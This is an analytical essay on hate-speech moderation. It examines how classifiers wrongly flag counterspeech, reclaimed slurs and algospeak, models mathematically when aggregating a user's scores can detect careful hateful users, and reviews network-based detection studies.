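Better classifiers, user-level rules and longer review queues all lead platforms to suspect posts they would otherwise pass as harmless. Some of these posts come from careful users hiding hate, but others come from people who quote an insult to condemn it, use a slur about themselves, or disguise a word because they expect a filter to misread it. Supporters of restraint can accept that coded hate does harm and still argue that catching more of it with current tools means punishing more innocent people, including many from the groups the rules are meant to protect.

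### Errors in both directions

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services, measuring wrongly flagged speech as well as missed hate. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services about five million queries, using four datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. The table covers three of these datasets. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly open, while SBIC focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

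| Service | Civil Comments: harmless posts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | SBIC: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
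| Perspective API | 3% | 21% | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

On SBIC, OpenAI's service and Perspective API missed more than half of the hateful posts. Lowering their thresholds would catch more of these posts but also flag more harmless ones. Google's service missed very little open hate, but it flagged most of the harmless posts in the same datasets. On ToxiGen, the fourth dataset, it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jews, although only 200 were hateful.

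These false alarm rates are probably much higher than those for ordinary posts, because the datasets contain many harmless posts that mention minorities or use rough language. The services may also have changed since 2024.

To find out why the services made mistakes, two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. Counterspeech, or speech that opposes hate, made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms, and reclaimed slurs made up as much as 10%. Neutral or descriptive sentences about minorities were a bigger problem. The two researchers also judged that between 2% and 13% of the supposed false alarms were hateful, so some of the dataset labels were wrong.

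### Quoting hate to oppose it

Someone who explains that the charge of Jewish greed comes from medieval stereotypes has to repeat the charge. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared harmful statements with replies that challenged them. On average, the longest sequence that a reply shared with the original statement was 3.4 words. A classifier that relies on those words will tend to score the two texts similarly.

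Perspective API's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 9%. Across replies to hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of those it had misclassified as using harmful language rather than mentioning it, but only 5% of the others. Instructions that explained this distinction reduced the errors, so better classifiers could solve part of the problem.

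At least one newer model still flags posts that quote hate to challenge it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models on HateCheck in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless posts) above 95%, but MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of the 173 posts that quoted hate to challenge it. Its explanations acknowledged the quotation but still counted the quoted words against the post. Wang and Song describe this problem only for MiniMax, so other current models may handle quotation better.

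User-level aggregation could make matters worse for people who often argue with hateful users. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied 104 Reddit communities devoted to hate. Counterspeech there was less toxic than hate speech, but its average toxicity score was 88% higher than that of other non-hateful comments. Someone who argued there every day could build up many high scores, and a rule that combined them might flag the account.

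Suspending people who post counterspeech could also remove a useful influence on newcomers who post hate. Hickey and colleagues matched newcomers who had posted hate and received counterspeech with similar newcomers who had received another kind of reply or none. Those who received counterspeech were less likely to keep posting in the community. Hostile counterspeech had about the same effect on whether they stayed, though it drew more hostile answers. The study was observational, so unmeasured differences between the newcomers could explain some of the effect.

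### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a minority sometimes use a slur about themselves to express pride or friendship. Meta's rules allow this if the intention is clear, but the text of a post may not show who wrote it or why.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. The annotators said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author was an outsider. They disagreed widely with one another in both cases. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.18 for insiders and 0.15 for outsiders. For two of the three slurs, Perspective API's scores matched the judgements about outsiders better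 than those about insiders, so it in effect treated authors as outsiders.

The researchers recruited the 21 people through AI research networks and don't claim that they represent their communities. Even so, the disagreement is a problem for any plan that relies on community members to supply the correct answer.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models on the same 300 posts. The models agreed little with the majority of annotators (kappa between −0.10 and 0.30). One model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers designed it to screen conversations with AI systems rather than social media posts.

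A clearer policy brought only limited improvement. Telling Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was not a violation lowered its average score by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model wrongly flagged fewer people but became more likely to miss real abuse. Most of the models in this test are old, but Wang and Song found signs of the same problem in a current one, GLM-5.3-Flash. It wrongly flagged 13 harmless posts about Black people, eight of which contained reclaimed slurs.

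### Disguised words with a harmless purpose

People also use algospeak to protect themselves from mistaken moderation. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators for *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*. The creators altered words such as "lesbian" because they expected the platform to restrict their videos unfairly, and they tried to choose spellings that would still let their audience find the videos. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* describes a sex educator who began writing "seggs" for "sex" after TikTok flagged or removed many of her videos. TikTok doesn't explicitly ban sex education, but she eventually lost her account.

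The practice extends well beyond sensitive subjects. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao examined algospeak in more than 200,000 videos from 96 YouTube channels, all retelling the plots of films.

Wrongful removals lead some people to use coded language, such as disguised spelling. A stricter system that treated this spelling as evidence against a user would penalise those people for adapting to the platform's earlier mistakes.

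It is less clear who suffers most from those mistakes. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 British TikTok users, and about 13% said the platform had removed something they posted. Disabled people were more likely to report a removal, even after the researchers accounted for whether they had posted on controversial topics. After the same adjustment, Black respondents were no more likely than white respondents to report one.

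Ungless and colleagues also describe a 2021 survey by Haimson and others of users on several platforms. Black and trans users reported that platforms had removed rule-abiding posts about their own experiences, whereas the removals that conservative users reported typically involved real violations. Both surveys rely on users' accounts of their own posts, which may not match the platforms' records.

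### How small error rates add up

Even a low error rate per post can affect most of the active users on a platform. As an illustration, suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless posts, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that it never flags a harmless user with n posts is 0.995ⁿ, so a rule that flags a user for one flagged post catches this share of harmless users:

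1 − 0.995ⁿ

The last column shows what happens if the rule requires three flagged posts instead.

| Harmless posts by the user | Expected wrong flags | Users caught by a one-flag rule | Users caught by a three-flag rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 87.6% |

Requiring three flags protects occasional posters but does little to protect people who have written 1,000 posts. A platform could instead use the share of a user's posts that are flagged, or count only flags on recent posts, as strike systems do.

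In practice, classifier errors are not independent, because they often cluster around particular subjects. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested classifiers on TikTok comments about immigration. Comments about border control made up about 1% of the test set but four to five times that share of the false alarms from classifiers trained on labels from language models. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only about 11 such comments.

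When a classifier's errors cluster on certain users, a platform wrongly flags fewer people, but the errors are harder to correct. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5% of posts by the 10% of users who write about a certain subject, and makes no mistakes about anyone else. The overall error rate is still 0.5% if everyone posts equally often. Among users with 1,000 posts, a one-flag rule now wrongly flags about 10%, instead of the 99% it would flag if the errors were spread evenly, but each of them can expect around 50 wrong flags. Neither a three-flag rule nor a rule based on the share of flagged posts would reliably protect them.

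A second example counts users instead of posts. Suppose a platform has 100,000 users, 1% of whom are careful hateful users. A rule catches half of these 1,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000.

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Careful hateful users | 1,000 | 500 |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 4,950 |

Only 9% of the flagged users are hateful. For that share to reach about half, the rule's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%, with the rule still catching as many careful users. Even 5% is optimistic, since the best formula on Gab wrongly flagged about 30% of the users who weren't hateful in the tests described earlier.

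### Judging people by their context

A rule that uses a person's connections or history can also lead to a suspension that no particular post explains. *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, which proposed a detector of this kind in 2018, acknowledges the risk of suspending someone for "contextual" factors and recommends using the detector only as a first step, before people or more specific methods assess the user. It also warns that an opaque model may contain biases that would harm some groups if the model were used without supervision.

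Some context is strong evidence about a person. In the paper's example, a user replied to a mention of the Holocaust by saying that something "should have happened long ago", and the user's profile displayed white supremacist imagery. The user chose both what to reply to and what imagery to display, so it seems fair to use those choices to interpret the words.

Connections are weaker grounds for a penalty because they depend partly on other people. Under Marzea and colleagues' relational formula, with the weights they learned on Twitter, a user with many flagged posts and no flagged connections gets 0.6. Users with no flagged posts can score higher. A journalist who covers extremism and follows 50 accounts, of which the count rule flags 40, would get 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Someone whose followers are all hateful accounts, there to harass them, would get 0.8.

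These two cases are made up, and the formula may rarely be applied to anyone like them. But neither person could remove the suspicion by changing what they write. They would also have no single post to defend if they were suspended for a high total, whereas a user can contest an ordinary strike by arguing that the platform misread the post.

### Reducing the cost of mistakes

The usual reply is that a flag doesn't have to lead to a suspension. In the second illustration, the rule wrongly flags about ten people for every careful user it catches. Acting on every flag is therefore worthwhile only if the action prevents about ten times as much harm per careful user as it causes per wrongly flagged user. A permanent ban would rarely meet that condition, but asking a user to reconsider a post, or not recommending the post to others, might.

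Human review can improve the odds. If reviewers recognised 80% of the careful users among those flagged and cleared 95% of the innocent ones, the platform would act against 400 careful users and about 248 innocent ones. These rates are hypothetical, and the disagreement over reclaimed slurs suggests that reviewers would do worse on some cases. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that moderators may trust a classifier's recommendation too readily. Sending reviewers only the cases a model is unsure about would not solve the problem. MiniMax's reported confidence was at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors, so most of them would never reach a person.

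Explanations and appeals let users correct some of the remaining mistakes. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explain the Flag* that people who get no reason for a removal cannot effectively contest it. Their system looks up derogatory terms in curated English, French and Greek vocabularies. A language model then decides whether the writer used the term offensively and explains why. The model's instructions cover reclaimed language and require it to treat quotations as non-hateful. In a human evaluation, the system outperformed language models without the vocabularies. Someone wrongly flagged for quoting a slur to condemn it could read such an explanation and show where it went wrong.

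Users can't challenge a restriction they don't know about, so reducing a post's reach is a fairer alternative to removing it only if the platform tells the user. In the TikTok survey, 14% of respondents believed the platform had limited the reach of their posts, but they often had to infer this from low view counts.

Restraint can also harm people. Hartmann and colleagues note that unmoderated hate makes people feel less safe and can drive them off a platform, which silences them just as a wrongful ban would. Classifiers also miss hate against some groups more often than others. Wang and Song tested four models on sentences that were identical except for the group named. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations for these misses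 often described the sentence as personal dislike or an attack on one individual. Giving the models a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably close the gap. If a platform used such a model to decide which posts were too ambiguous to act on, women would get less protection than other groups against the same words.

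## Why adding up low scores can miss a careful user

Supporters of user-level aggregation expect weak signals to add up, so that fifty posts scoring 0.3 might reveal a hateful user even though one such post proves little. Marzea and colleagues warn that all their procedures may miss a user whose posts all score below the post threshold, whether through code or "consistent gas-lighting". The warning holds for a count of flagged posts, but the distributional formula can sometimes find such a user.

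### What the formulas do with unflagged posts

A careful user's count stays at 0 however many posts they write. Lowering the user threshold doesn't help, because a rule that flagged a count of 0 would flag everyone, including many harmless users. Adding more classifiers helps only if one of them recognises the code. Goel and colleagues used three, and treated a post as harmless only if all three agreed that it was. A user whose posts got past all three would still go into the study's lowest group, along with people who had never posted anything hateful.

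The relational formula starts from the same count, so it can flag a careful user only because of the user's connections.

Five of the distributional formula's ten bins lie below a post threshold of 0.5. The table shows three made-up users, each with eight unflagged posts. The weights are also made up, with −1 for the lowest bin and 1 for the bin from 0.4 to 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, the total uses the share of posts in each bin instead of the softmax.

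| User | Posts from 0 to 0.1 | Posts from 0.4 to 0.5 | Count | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 8 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Careful user whose coded posts score 0.45 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Careful user whose coded posts score 0.05 | 8 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

The formula easily separates the careful user who scores 0.45 from the ordinary user, but no choice of weights can separate the one who scores 0.05, because that user's bins are identical to the ordinary user's. The warning is therefore too strong for this formula, which fails only if a careful user's low scores look like those of ordinary users.

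Applying the softmax to raw counts could undo some of this advantage. For a user with 120 posts in the lowest bin and 80 between 0.4 and 0.5, the 80 suspicious posts would add almost nothing to the total. The platform could avoid this by first dividing each count by the user's number of posts.

### How small differences add up

Whether low scores can reveal a careful user depends on how much they differ from ordinary scores and how much ordinary scores vary. The average is the simplest rule that uses every score, and four quantities determine how well it works:

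- f is the share of the user's posts that are coded.
- δ is how much higher a coded post scores than an ordinary post, on average.
- σ is the spread (standard deviation) of scores from one post to the next.
- s is the spread between ordinary users' long-run averages, which exists because some people always write more heatedly than others.

If a share f of the posts score δ higher, the user's average rises by fδ. Chance also moves the average, but less as the number of posts, n, grows, because high and low scores cancel out. This part of the variance is σ²/n. Lasting differences between users add s², which does not shrink. Dividing the rise by the combined spread gives the separation:

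separation = fδ / √(σ²/n + s²)

Signal detection theory uses the same kind of ratio. A separation of 0 means careful users' averages are distributed exactly like everyone else's. The next table shows the share of careful users a platform would catch at each separation, assuming averages follow a bell curve and the platform sets its user threshold to flag either 5% or 1% of ordinary users.

| Separation | Careful users caught if 5% of ordinary users are flagged | Careful users caught if 1% of ordinary users are flagged |
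|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.33 | 9% | 2% |
| 1.67 | 51% | 25% |
| 3 | 91% | 75% |

Suppose coded posts score on average only 0.05 higher than ordinary ones (δ = 0.05), and scores vary by 0.10 from post to post (σ = 0.10). No single post could reveal the user, because the difference is half the usual variation. The table shows the separation as posts accumulate.

| Number of posts | s = 0, all posts coded | s = 0, a fifth coded | s = 0.03, all posts coded | s = 0.03, a fifth coded |
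|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 36 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.58 | 0.32 |
| 900 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.67 | 0.33 |

With s = 0, weak signals reinforce each other. A user who posts only coded messages reaches a separation of 3 after 36 posts, even though each post may score far below the threshold. If only a fifth of the posts are coded, the average rises a fifth as much, so the noise must also fall to a fifth for the same separation. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of posts, so this takes 25 times as many posts, or 900.

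With s = 0.03, a longer history soon stops helping, because the separation can never exceed fδ/s. That limit is 1.67 for the user who writes only in code and 0.33 for the one who does so a fifth of the time. A platform that accepted false alarms on 5% of ordinary users would catch about half of the careful users at 1.67 but only 9% at 0.33, not much more than the 5% it would catch by choosing users at random.

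Adding up scores can amplify a small difference, but if δ is 0, the separation is 0 for any number of posts and any values of σ and s.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each post provides independent evidence, but posts in the same argument tend to resemble one another. If the 36 posts came from six arguments of six posts each, and scores within an argument had a correlation of 0.4, they would provide as much evidence as 12 independent posts. The separation would then be about 1.7 instead of 3.

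*Proto-clinical optoretinography dependence on temporal and spatial resolution* reports a similar effect in measurements of the retina's response to light. Averaging separate recordings reduced the noise almost exactly as the square-root rule predicts. Averaging neighbouring points in the same scan helped less, and the benefit levelled off at about 300 micrometres, probably because those points shared some of their noise.

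The formula also assumes that a careful user's harmless posts are typical of everyone's, that all careful users have the same f and δ, and that coded and ordinary scores vary by the same amount. Real scores can't go below 0 or above 1, and they often cluster near 0, so the bell curve gives only a rough estimate of the share of users caught.

An average also ignores the shape of a user's scores, which the distributional formula uses, but in this example the shape adds little evidence. If a fifth of the posts score 0.05 higher, the spread of the user's scores rises only from 0.100 to about 0.102. Detecting that change with a separation of 3 would take about 11,000 posts, even if all ordinary users had the same spread. Bins are more useful when coded posts score well above ordinary ones.

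### Why ordinary users differ

A user's average score may be high for reasons other than hate. Someone who swears about football will score higher than someone who posts recipes, and so will someone who argues with hateful users every day. Scoring more of a user's posts measures the average more precisely, but doesn't explain why it is high. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) discusses how some LGBTQ people use mock rudeness with one another to cope with hostility. Software that scores the words without recognising this purpose can mistake it for abuse.

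There is also no clear gap between abusive users and everyone else. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) found that most toxic tweets came from the many users with low or moderate toxicity, rather than from a few extremely toxic ones. The study measured toxicity, not hate, but if hate scores are spread similarly, a careful user's slightly raised average would be hard to pick out.

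The value of s probably varies between platforms. Marzea and colleagues plotted users' average scores on Twitter, Gab and Parler and found a different distribution on each. The plots don't give a value for s because they include hateful users as well as ordinary ones, but the differences suggest that each platform should measure its own.

Researchers who look for hidden messages in images face a similar problem. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) reviews methods for finding the one person, among many innocent users, who hides messages in some of the pictures they share. The methods have to handle differences between users' pictures as well as the slight changes that hiding a message causes. According to the review, an analyst can also make a short list of the most suspicious users instead of naming one. A platform could do the same, but at a separation of 0.33 most careful users would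 not make a short list.

Comparing each user only with people who write about the same subjects might reduce s. If s fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the highest possible separation would rise from 1.67 to 5 for a user who writes only in code, and from 0.33 to 1 for a user who writes in code a fifth of the time. But the comparison could also reduce δ. If coded posts score higher only because they are about immigration, they will score no higher than other posts about immigration.

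Using several kinds of score might help more. *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity* examines how brain cells represent an animal's location. It tests a theory that noise shared between cells limits the information in a large group only if part of that noise changes the cells' activity in the same way as the signal does. A user's average hate score can only go up or down, so every lasting difference between users interferes with the signal. With a separate score for profanity, a platform could see that swearing raises the football fan's average but doesn't explain the careful user's.

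### Posts near the threshold and posts far below it

The value of δ depends on how a user avoids the classifier. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) models moderation as a game in which the platform sets a filter and users respond to it. Each user gains by moving a post towards a harmful trend, but incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the post's distance from what they originally meant to say.

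Without a filter, the user would change the post until further change was no longer worthwhile. If the filter would remove that version but allow the original, the user does best to post the closest version the filter allows, which lies exactly on the boundary. If the filter would remove the original too, the user either moves the post to the boundary or leaves it alone, whichever is worth more to them.

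People who behave like this should produce many scores just below the threshold. Suppose ordinary posts average 0.15 and this user's hateful posts score 0.45, so δ is 0.30. If every post is hateful, two posts are enough for a separation above 3, even with s at 0.03. If only a fifth are hateful, the average's separation can't exceed 2, but the bins still provide strong evidence. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve with σ = 0.10, fewer than 1 in 100 fall between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with at least 20 in 100 of this user's scores.

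But bunching near the threshold does not prove hate, because in the model, people whose original posts were acceptable also follow the trend until the filter stops them. Ahmadi and colleagues even recommend a threshold that leaves a large share of content near the boundary, because this limits how far people follow the trend. Their results come from mathematics and simulated data, and assume that users can predict how the filter will respond to each change.

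A user who writes in code may not need to go near the boundary. Replacing a slur with a household word can remove most of the evidence at once and leave the post with an ordinary score. The fear speech in Indian WhatsApp groups, for example, scored close to other messages that mentioned Muslims. Even a negative δ is possible. The Twitter study that found hateful users used fewer words of hate and anger than normal users suggests that some hateful people may have below-average scores. Flagging low averages would not solve this, because many polite people have them too.

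The same posts can also have a different δ on different classifiers. The six coded or implied texts that Marzea and colleagues tested average 0.31 on the Jigsaw classifier, 0.10 on deHateBERT and 0.39 on DistilBERT. If ordinary posts averaged 0.10 on all three (an invented baseline), δ would be about 0.21 for Jigsaw, 0 for deHateBERT and 0.29 for DistilBERT. The six texts are illustrations rather than a sample, so we can't use these figures to estimate δ for typical users. But they show how aggregation could work with one classifier and fail with another on the same posts.

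### Hiding among harmless posts

Most people who post hate also post about other things, and each harmless post makes the user's average score less informative. The next table compares an open user, whose ten hateful posts each score 0.80, with a careful user, whose ten hateful posts each score 0.40. Every harmless post scores 0.10, and the post threshold is 0.5.

| Harmless posts added | Average, open user | Average, careful user | Count, open user | Count, careful user | Maximum, open user | Maximum, careful user |
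|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Harmless posts don't affect the count or the maximum, so both still identify the open user after 90 of them. The count never detects the careful user. The average detects the careful user at first, but after 90 harmless posts that user's average is only 0.03 above the ordinary level, about the same as the lasting difference between ordinary users in the earlier example.

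A maximum rule could catch the careful user with a user threshold of 0.40, but it would also flag many ordinary users who post often. If ordinary scores followed a bell curve around 0.10 with a spread of 0.10, about 13% of ordinary users with 100 posts and 74% of those with 1,000 would have at least one post at 0.40 or above. The maximum is also poor at detecting small differences. In the example with 36 coded posts and s = 0, the average gives a separation of 3, but the maximum gives only about 1 because it uses only one of the 36 scores.

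Users can dilute their toxic tweets without meaning to. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* found that highly active users had, on average, a smaller share of toxic tweets than less active users. A rule based on averages would therefore tend to miss active users, even if they posted more toxic tweets in total.

For a user with a fixed number of coded posts, k, and no lasting differences between users, the separation is kδ/(σ√n), where n is the user's total number of posts, so it halves each time n quadruples. For the user with 36 coded posts, the separation is 3 with no other posts, 1.5 after adding 108 harmless posts, and 0.6 with 900 posts in all.

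Researchers study this difficulty under the name multiple instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole set of items (here, a user's posts) instead of to each one. In *Multiple Instance Learning*, Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) call the share of items in a positive set that reveal its label the witness rate, which corresponds to f. They tested 16 methods on sets of alphabet letters and sets of simulated particle collisions, varying the witness rate. All the methods became less accurate at classifying whole sets as the witness rate fell. The test isolates the effect of dilution because the researchers built the sets artificially, with no other connection between the items.

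Their survey also describes ways to limit dilution, such as averaging only the highest-ranking items in a set and, separately, the lowest-ranking ones. In the table, the careful user's ten highest scores would average 0.40 no matter how many harmless posts there were. But an ordinary user's ten highest scores rise as the user posts more, so a platform would have to compare users with similar numbers of posts.

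Another method comes from spam detection, where senders add innocent words to hide the ones that filters look for. Treating an email as a set of separate passages worked well against this. A platform could similarly divide a user's posts by subject. Suppose 180 of a user's 900 posts are coded, and all 180 are among the user's 200 posts about housing. Looking only at the housing posts raises f from 0.2 to 0.9. With s = 0.03, the separation rises from 0.33 to 1.46, if ordinary posts about housing score no higher than other posts.

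No way of combining scores can overcome dilution completely. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* examines how to detect a small share of shifted observations among many ordinary ones. It describes a boundary, set by how rare the shifted observations are and how large the shift is, beyond which even the best test can't reliably detect them as the number of observations grows. In some cases, the best test succeeds but a test based on the largest observation fails, which is another reason not to rely on a maximum. The theory assumes that the ordinary noise is known exactly, so detection would be harder on a platform whose users differ in lasting ways.

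### Abuse that no single post contains

Even a classifier that scores each post correctly can miss sustained subtle abuse. In the earlier example, 5 of every 100 people who wrote "Guess who gets the keys" meant it as an attack, so the correct score for the sentence alone is 0.05. Two people could each write 30 comments with a correct score of 0.05, one hinting at the same minority every time and the other making sarcastic remarks about 30 unrelated subjects, including the council, a landlord and a referee.

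| | Hints about one minority | Remarks about 30 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 30 | 30 |
| Flagged posts | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Highest score | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Posts in the lowest bin | 30 | 30 |

Any rule that takes only the list of scores must give both people the same result, because the lists are identical. Better weights, a lower threshold or another thousand comments of the same kind would not change this. The repeated target is the evidence that distinguishes the two people, and it is lost when the classifier reduces each comment to a number.

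The earlier calculation, in which repeated comments quickly raised the probability of hostility, still holds. But a platform can use that evidence only if it recognises that the comments are of the same kind, and it can't tell that from the scores alone.

Carbonneau and colleagues' survey of multiple instance learning includes two comparable cases. A program can detect a traffic jam in a picture by recognising and counting the cars. Counting works because each car is visible on its own, even though one car is not a jam. Subtle abuse is more like the second case, in which a program has to tell whether a person in a video is picking up a package or leaving it behind. Both videos could contain the same frames, so the program needs their order. The survey concludes that methods that analyse the whole set do better when the answer depends on a combination of items.

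A system for detecting sustained abuse would therefore need to read a user's comments together, along with the posts they answer. A language model could process all 30 comments at once and judge whether they share a target. This would still be a user-level judgement, but it would combine texts instead of scores. A shared target would not always indicate hate speech, since all 30 comments could be hints about one landlord.

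### Measuring the difference for real users

The values of δ, σ and s in the worked examples are invented, and no published study directly measures δ for careful users. The closest is the dog-whistle experiment by Mendelsohn and colleagues, which compared hateful sentences only with other hateful sentences. Measuring δ would also require comparing them with ordinary posts.

A suitable experiment would start with random samples of users' posts from a platform that removes hate speech. People who know the relevant codes would read each user's posts in context, without seeing the scores, and mark which posts were coded and hateful. The Parler labels would not work here because the annotators mostly saw posts that the classifier had scored highly. The researchers would then keep the hateful users whose posts all scored below the post threshold and match them with ordinary users who wrote about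 similar subjects in the same language.

The difference between the average scores of the coded posts and the matched ordinary posts would be δ. The same data would give f, σ and s. The researchers could repeat the scoring with several classifiers, then test the formula by predicting how many careful users in a new sample they would catch by averaging each user's scores.

If σ were 0.10 and s were 0.03, 50 coded posts from each of 100 careful users and 50 ordinary posts from each of 100 ordinary users would be enough to estimate δ to within about 0.01. That would easily distinguish a δ of 0.05 from zero.

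Finding the careful users would be much harder. If 1% of users were careful, the researchers would need to examine about 10,000 people to find 100. Reading 50 posts by each person would take one annotator 5,000 hours at 100 posts an hour, and the annotator would have to read more than 50 posts by many of the careful users because only some of their posts are coded. Starting with accounts that other users had reported would be faster, but people report what they recognise, so the sample would contain too few users who write in the least familiar codes.

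## What connections, reactions and posting history reveal

If a classifier scores a careful user's posts like everyone else's, a platform needs other evidence. It usually has records of which accounts the user follows and reposts, who likes or dislikes the user's comments, and what else the user has written. Researchers have tested all three kinds of evidence on hateful users or hateful posts in general, but they haven't separately measured how many careful users this evidence helps catch.

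### Who retweets whom

*Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* uses a sample of 100,386 users from October 2017, with up to 200 tweets from each and 2.3 million links showing who retweeted whom. The researchers wanted people to label some of these users as hateful or not, but a random selection would have contained very few hateful users, and a search for slurs would have found only the most openly hateful.

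They therefore started with 23 terms that rarely appear in harmless tweets, such as ones favoured by Holocaust deniers. Everyone who had used one of these terms got a value of 1, and everyone else got 0. The researchers then replaced each user's value with the average of that value and the values of the people the user had retweeted, and did this twice. Someone who never used the terms but often retweeted people who did would end up with a high value. Finally, they randomly selected up to 1,500 users from each quarter of the scale.

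Paid online workers judged 4,972 of these users and labelled 544 as hateful. They considered each user's whole profile and had examples of known code words, so they could label someone hateful without finding an openly hateful tweet. This makes their labels better suited than most to careful users.

About 41% of the hateful users' retweets were of other hateful users, 71 times what their share of the sample would predict. But the researchers had used the same retweet links to decide whom to label, which favours hateful users who are close to one another, so the true clustering on Twitter was probably weaker. Hateful users who kept away from the others could be labelled only if they were among the at most 1,500 people drawn from the bottom quarter of the scale, which presumably held most of the sample.

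The hateful users wrote fewer words of hate and anger than normal users did, but they swore more and their sentences were more negative. A base classifier might therefore score them slightly higher, but the same features could equally raise the scores of users who swear a lot without being hateful.

To find out what the retweet network adds, the researchers compared two kinds of model. The first used a numerical summary of each user's own tweets and statistics such as follower count. It ranked a randomly chosen hateful user above a randomly chosen normal one 88% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.52. The second, GraphSage, added the same information about the user's neighbours in the retweet network, labelled or not. It ranked such pairs correctly 95% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.67. Leaving out follower counts and similar statistics barely changed GraphSage's results, so the improvement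 came mostly from what the neighbours wrote.

GraphSage was also better at identifying accounts that Twitter later suspended, a test that didn't depend on the workers' labels. But Twitter also suspends people for reasons other than hate, and three months after data collection it had suspended only 96 of the 544 hateful users.

### Careful users and their neighbours

Under Marzea and colleagues' relational formula, a careful user's total depends entirely on how many of their followers and followees the count rule flags. The table shows the totals for four made-up users, calculated with the weights the researchers learned on each platform.

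| User | Followers flagged | Followees flagged | Total, Twitter | Total, Gab | Total, Parler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly hateful, no flagged connections | 0% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Careful, among openly hateful users | 50% | 80% | 1.60 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Careful, among other careful users | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful, mostly among ordinary users | 0% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

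With the Twitter and Parler weights, the careful user with openly hateful friends gets a higher total than the openly hateful loner. On Gab, connections count for so little that a careful user's total can't exceed 0.20, even if the rule flags every follower and followee.

A careful user whose friends are also careful scores 0 on every platform, as does a harmless person with harmless friends, and changing the weights would not separate the two. This case is likely to be common wherever a group shares a code, because a classifier that can't detect the code in the user's posts will also miss it in the friends' posts.

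GraphSage might do better with such a group because it learns from the neighbours' words instead of their flags. If annotators had labelled some members as hateful, the model could learn other words the group shares. The annotators would still have to recognise the code.

### Hateful users with harmless neighbours

Connections also do little to identify hateful users who avoid other hateful people. Das, Saha and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this limitation of their method in *You too Brutus! Trapping Hateful Users in Social Media*. They compared text models with graph models on the 2017 Twitter data and on 798 Gab users, whom two annotators had labelled after reading their posts.

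The best graph model, AGNN, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Trained on 80% of the labelled users, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.83 on Gab and 0.79 on Twitter, compared with 0.78 and 0.76 for the best text models. The gap was wider when the models were trained on only 5% of the labelled users. AGNN still reached 0.79 and 0.78, while the best text-model scores fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

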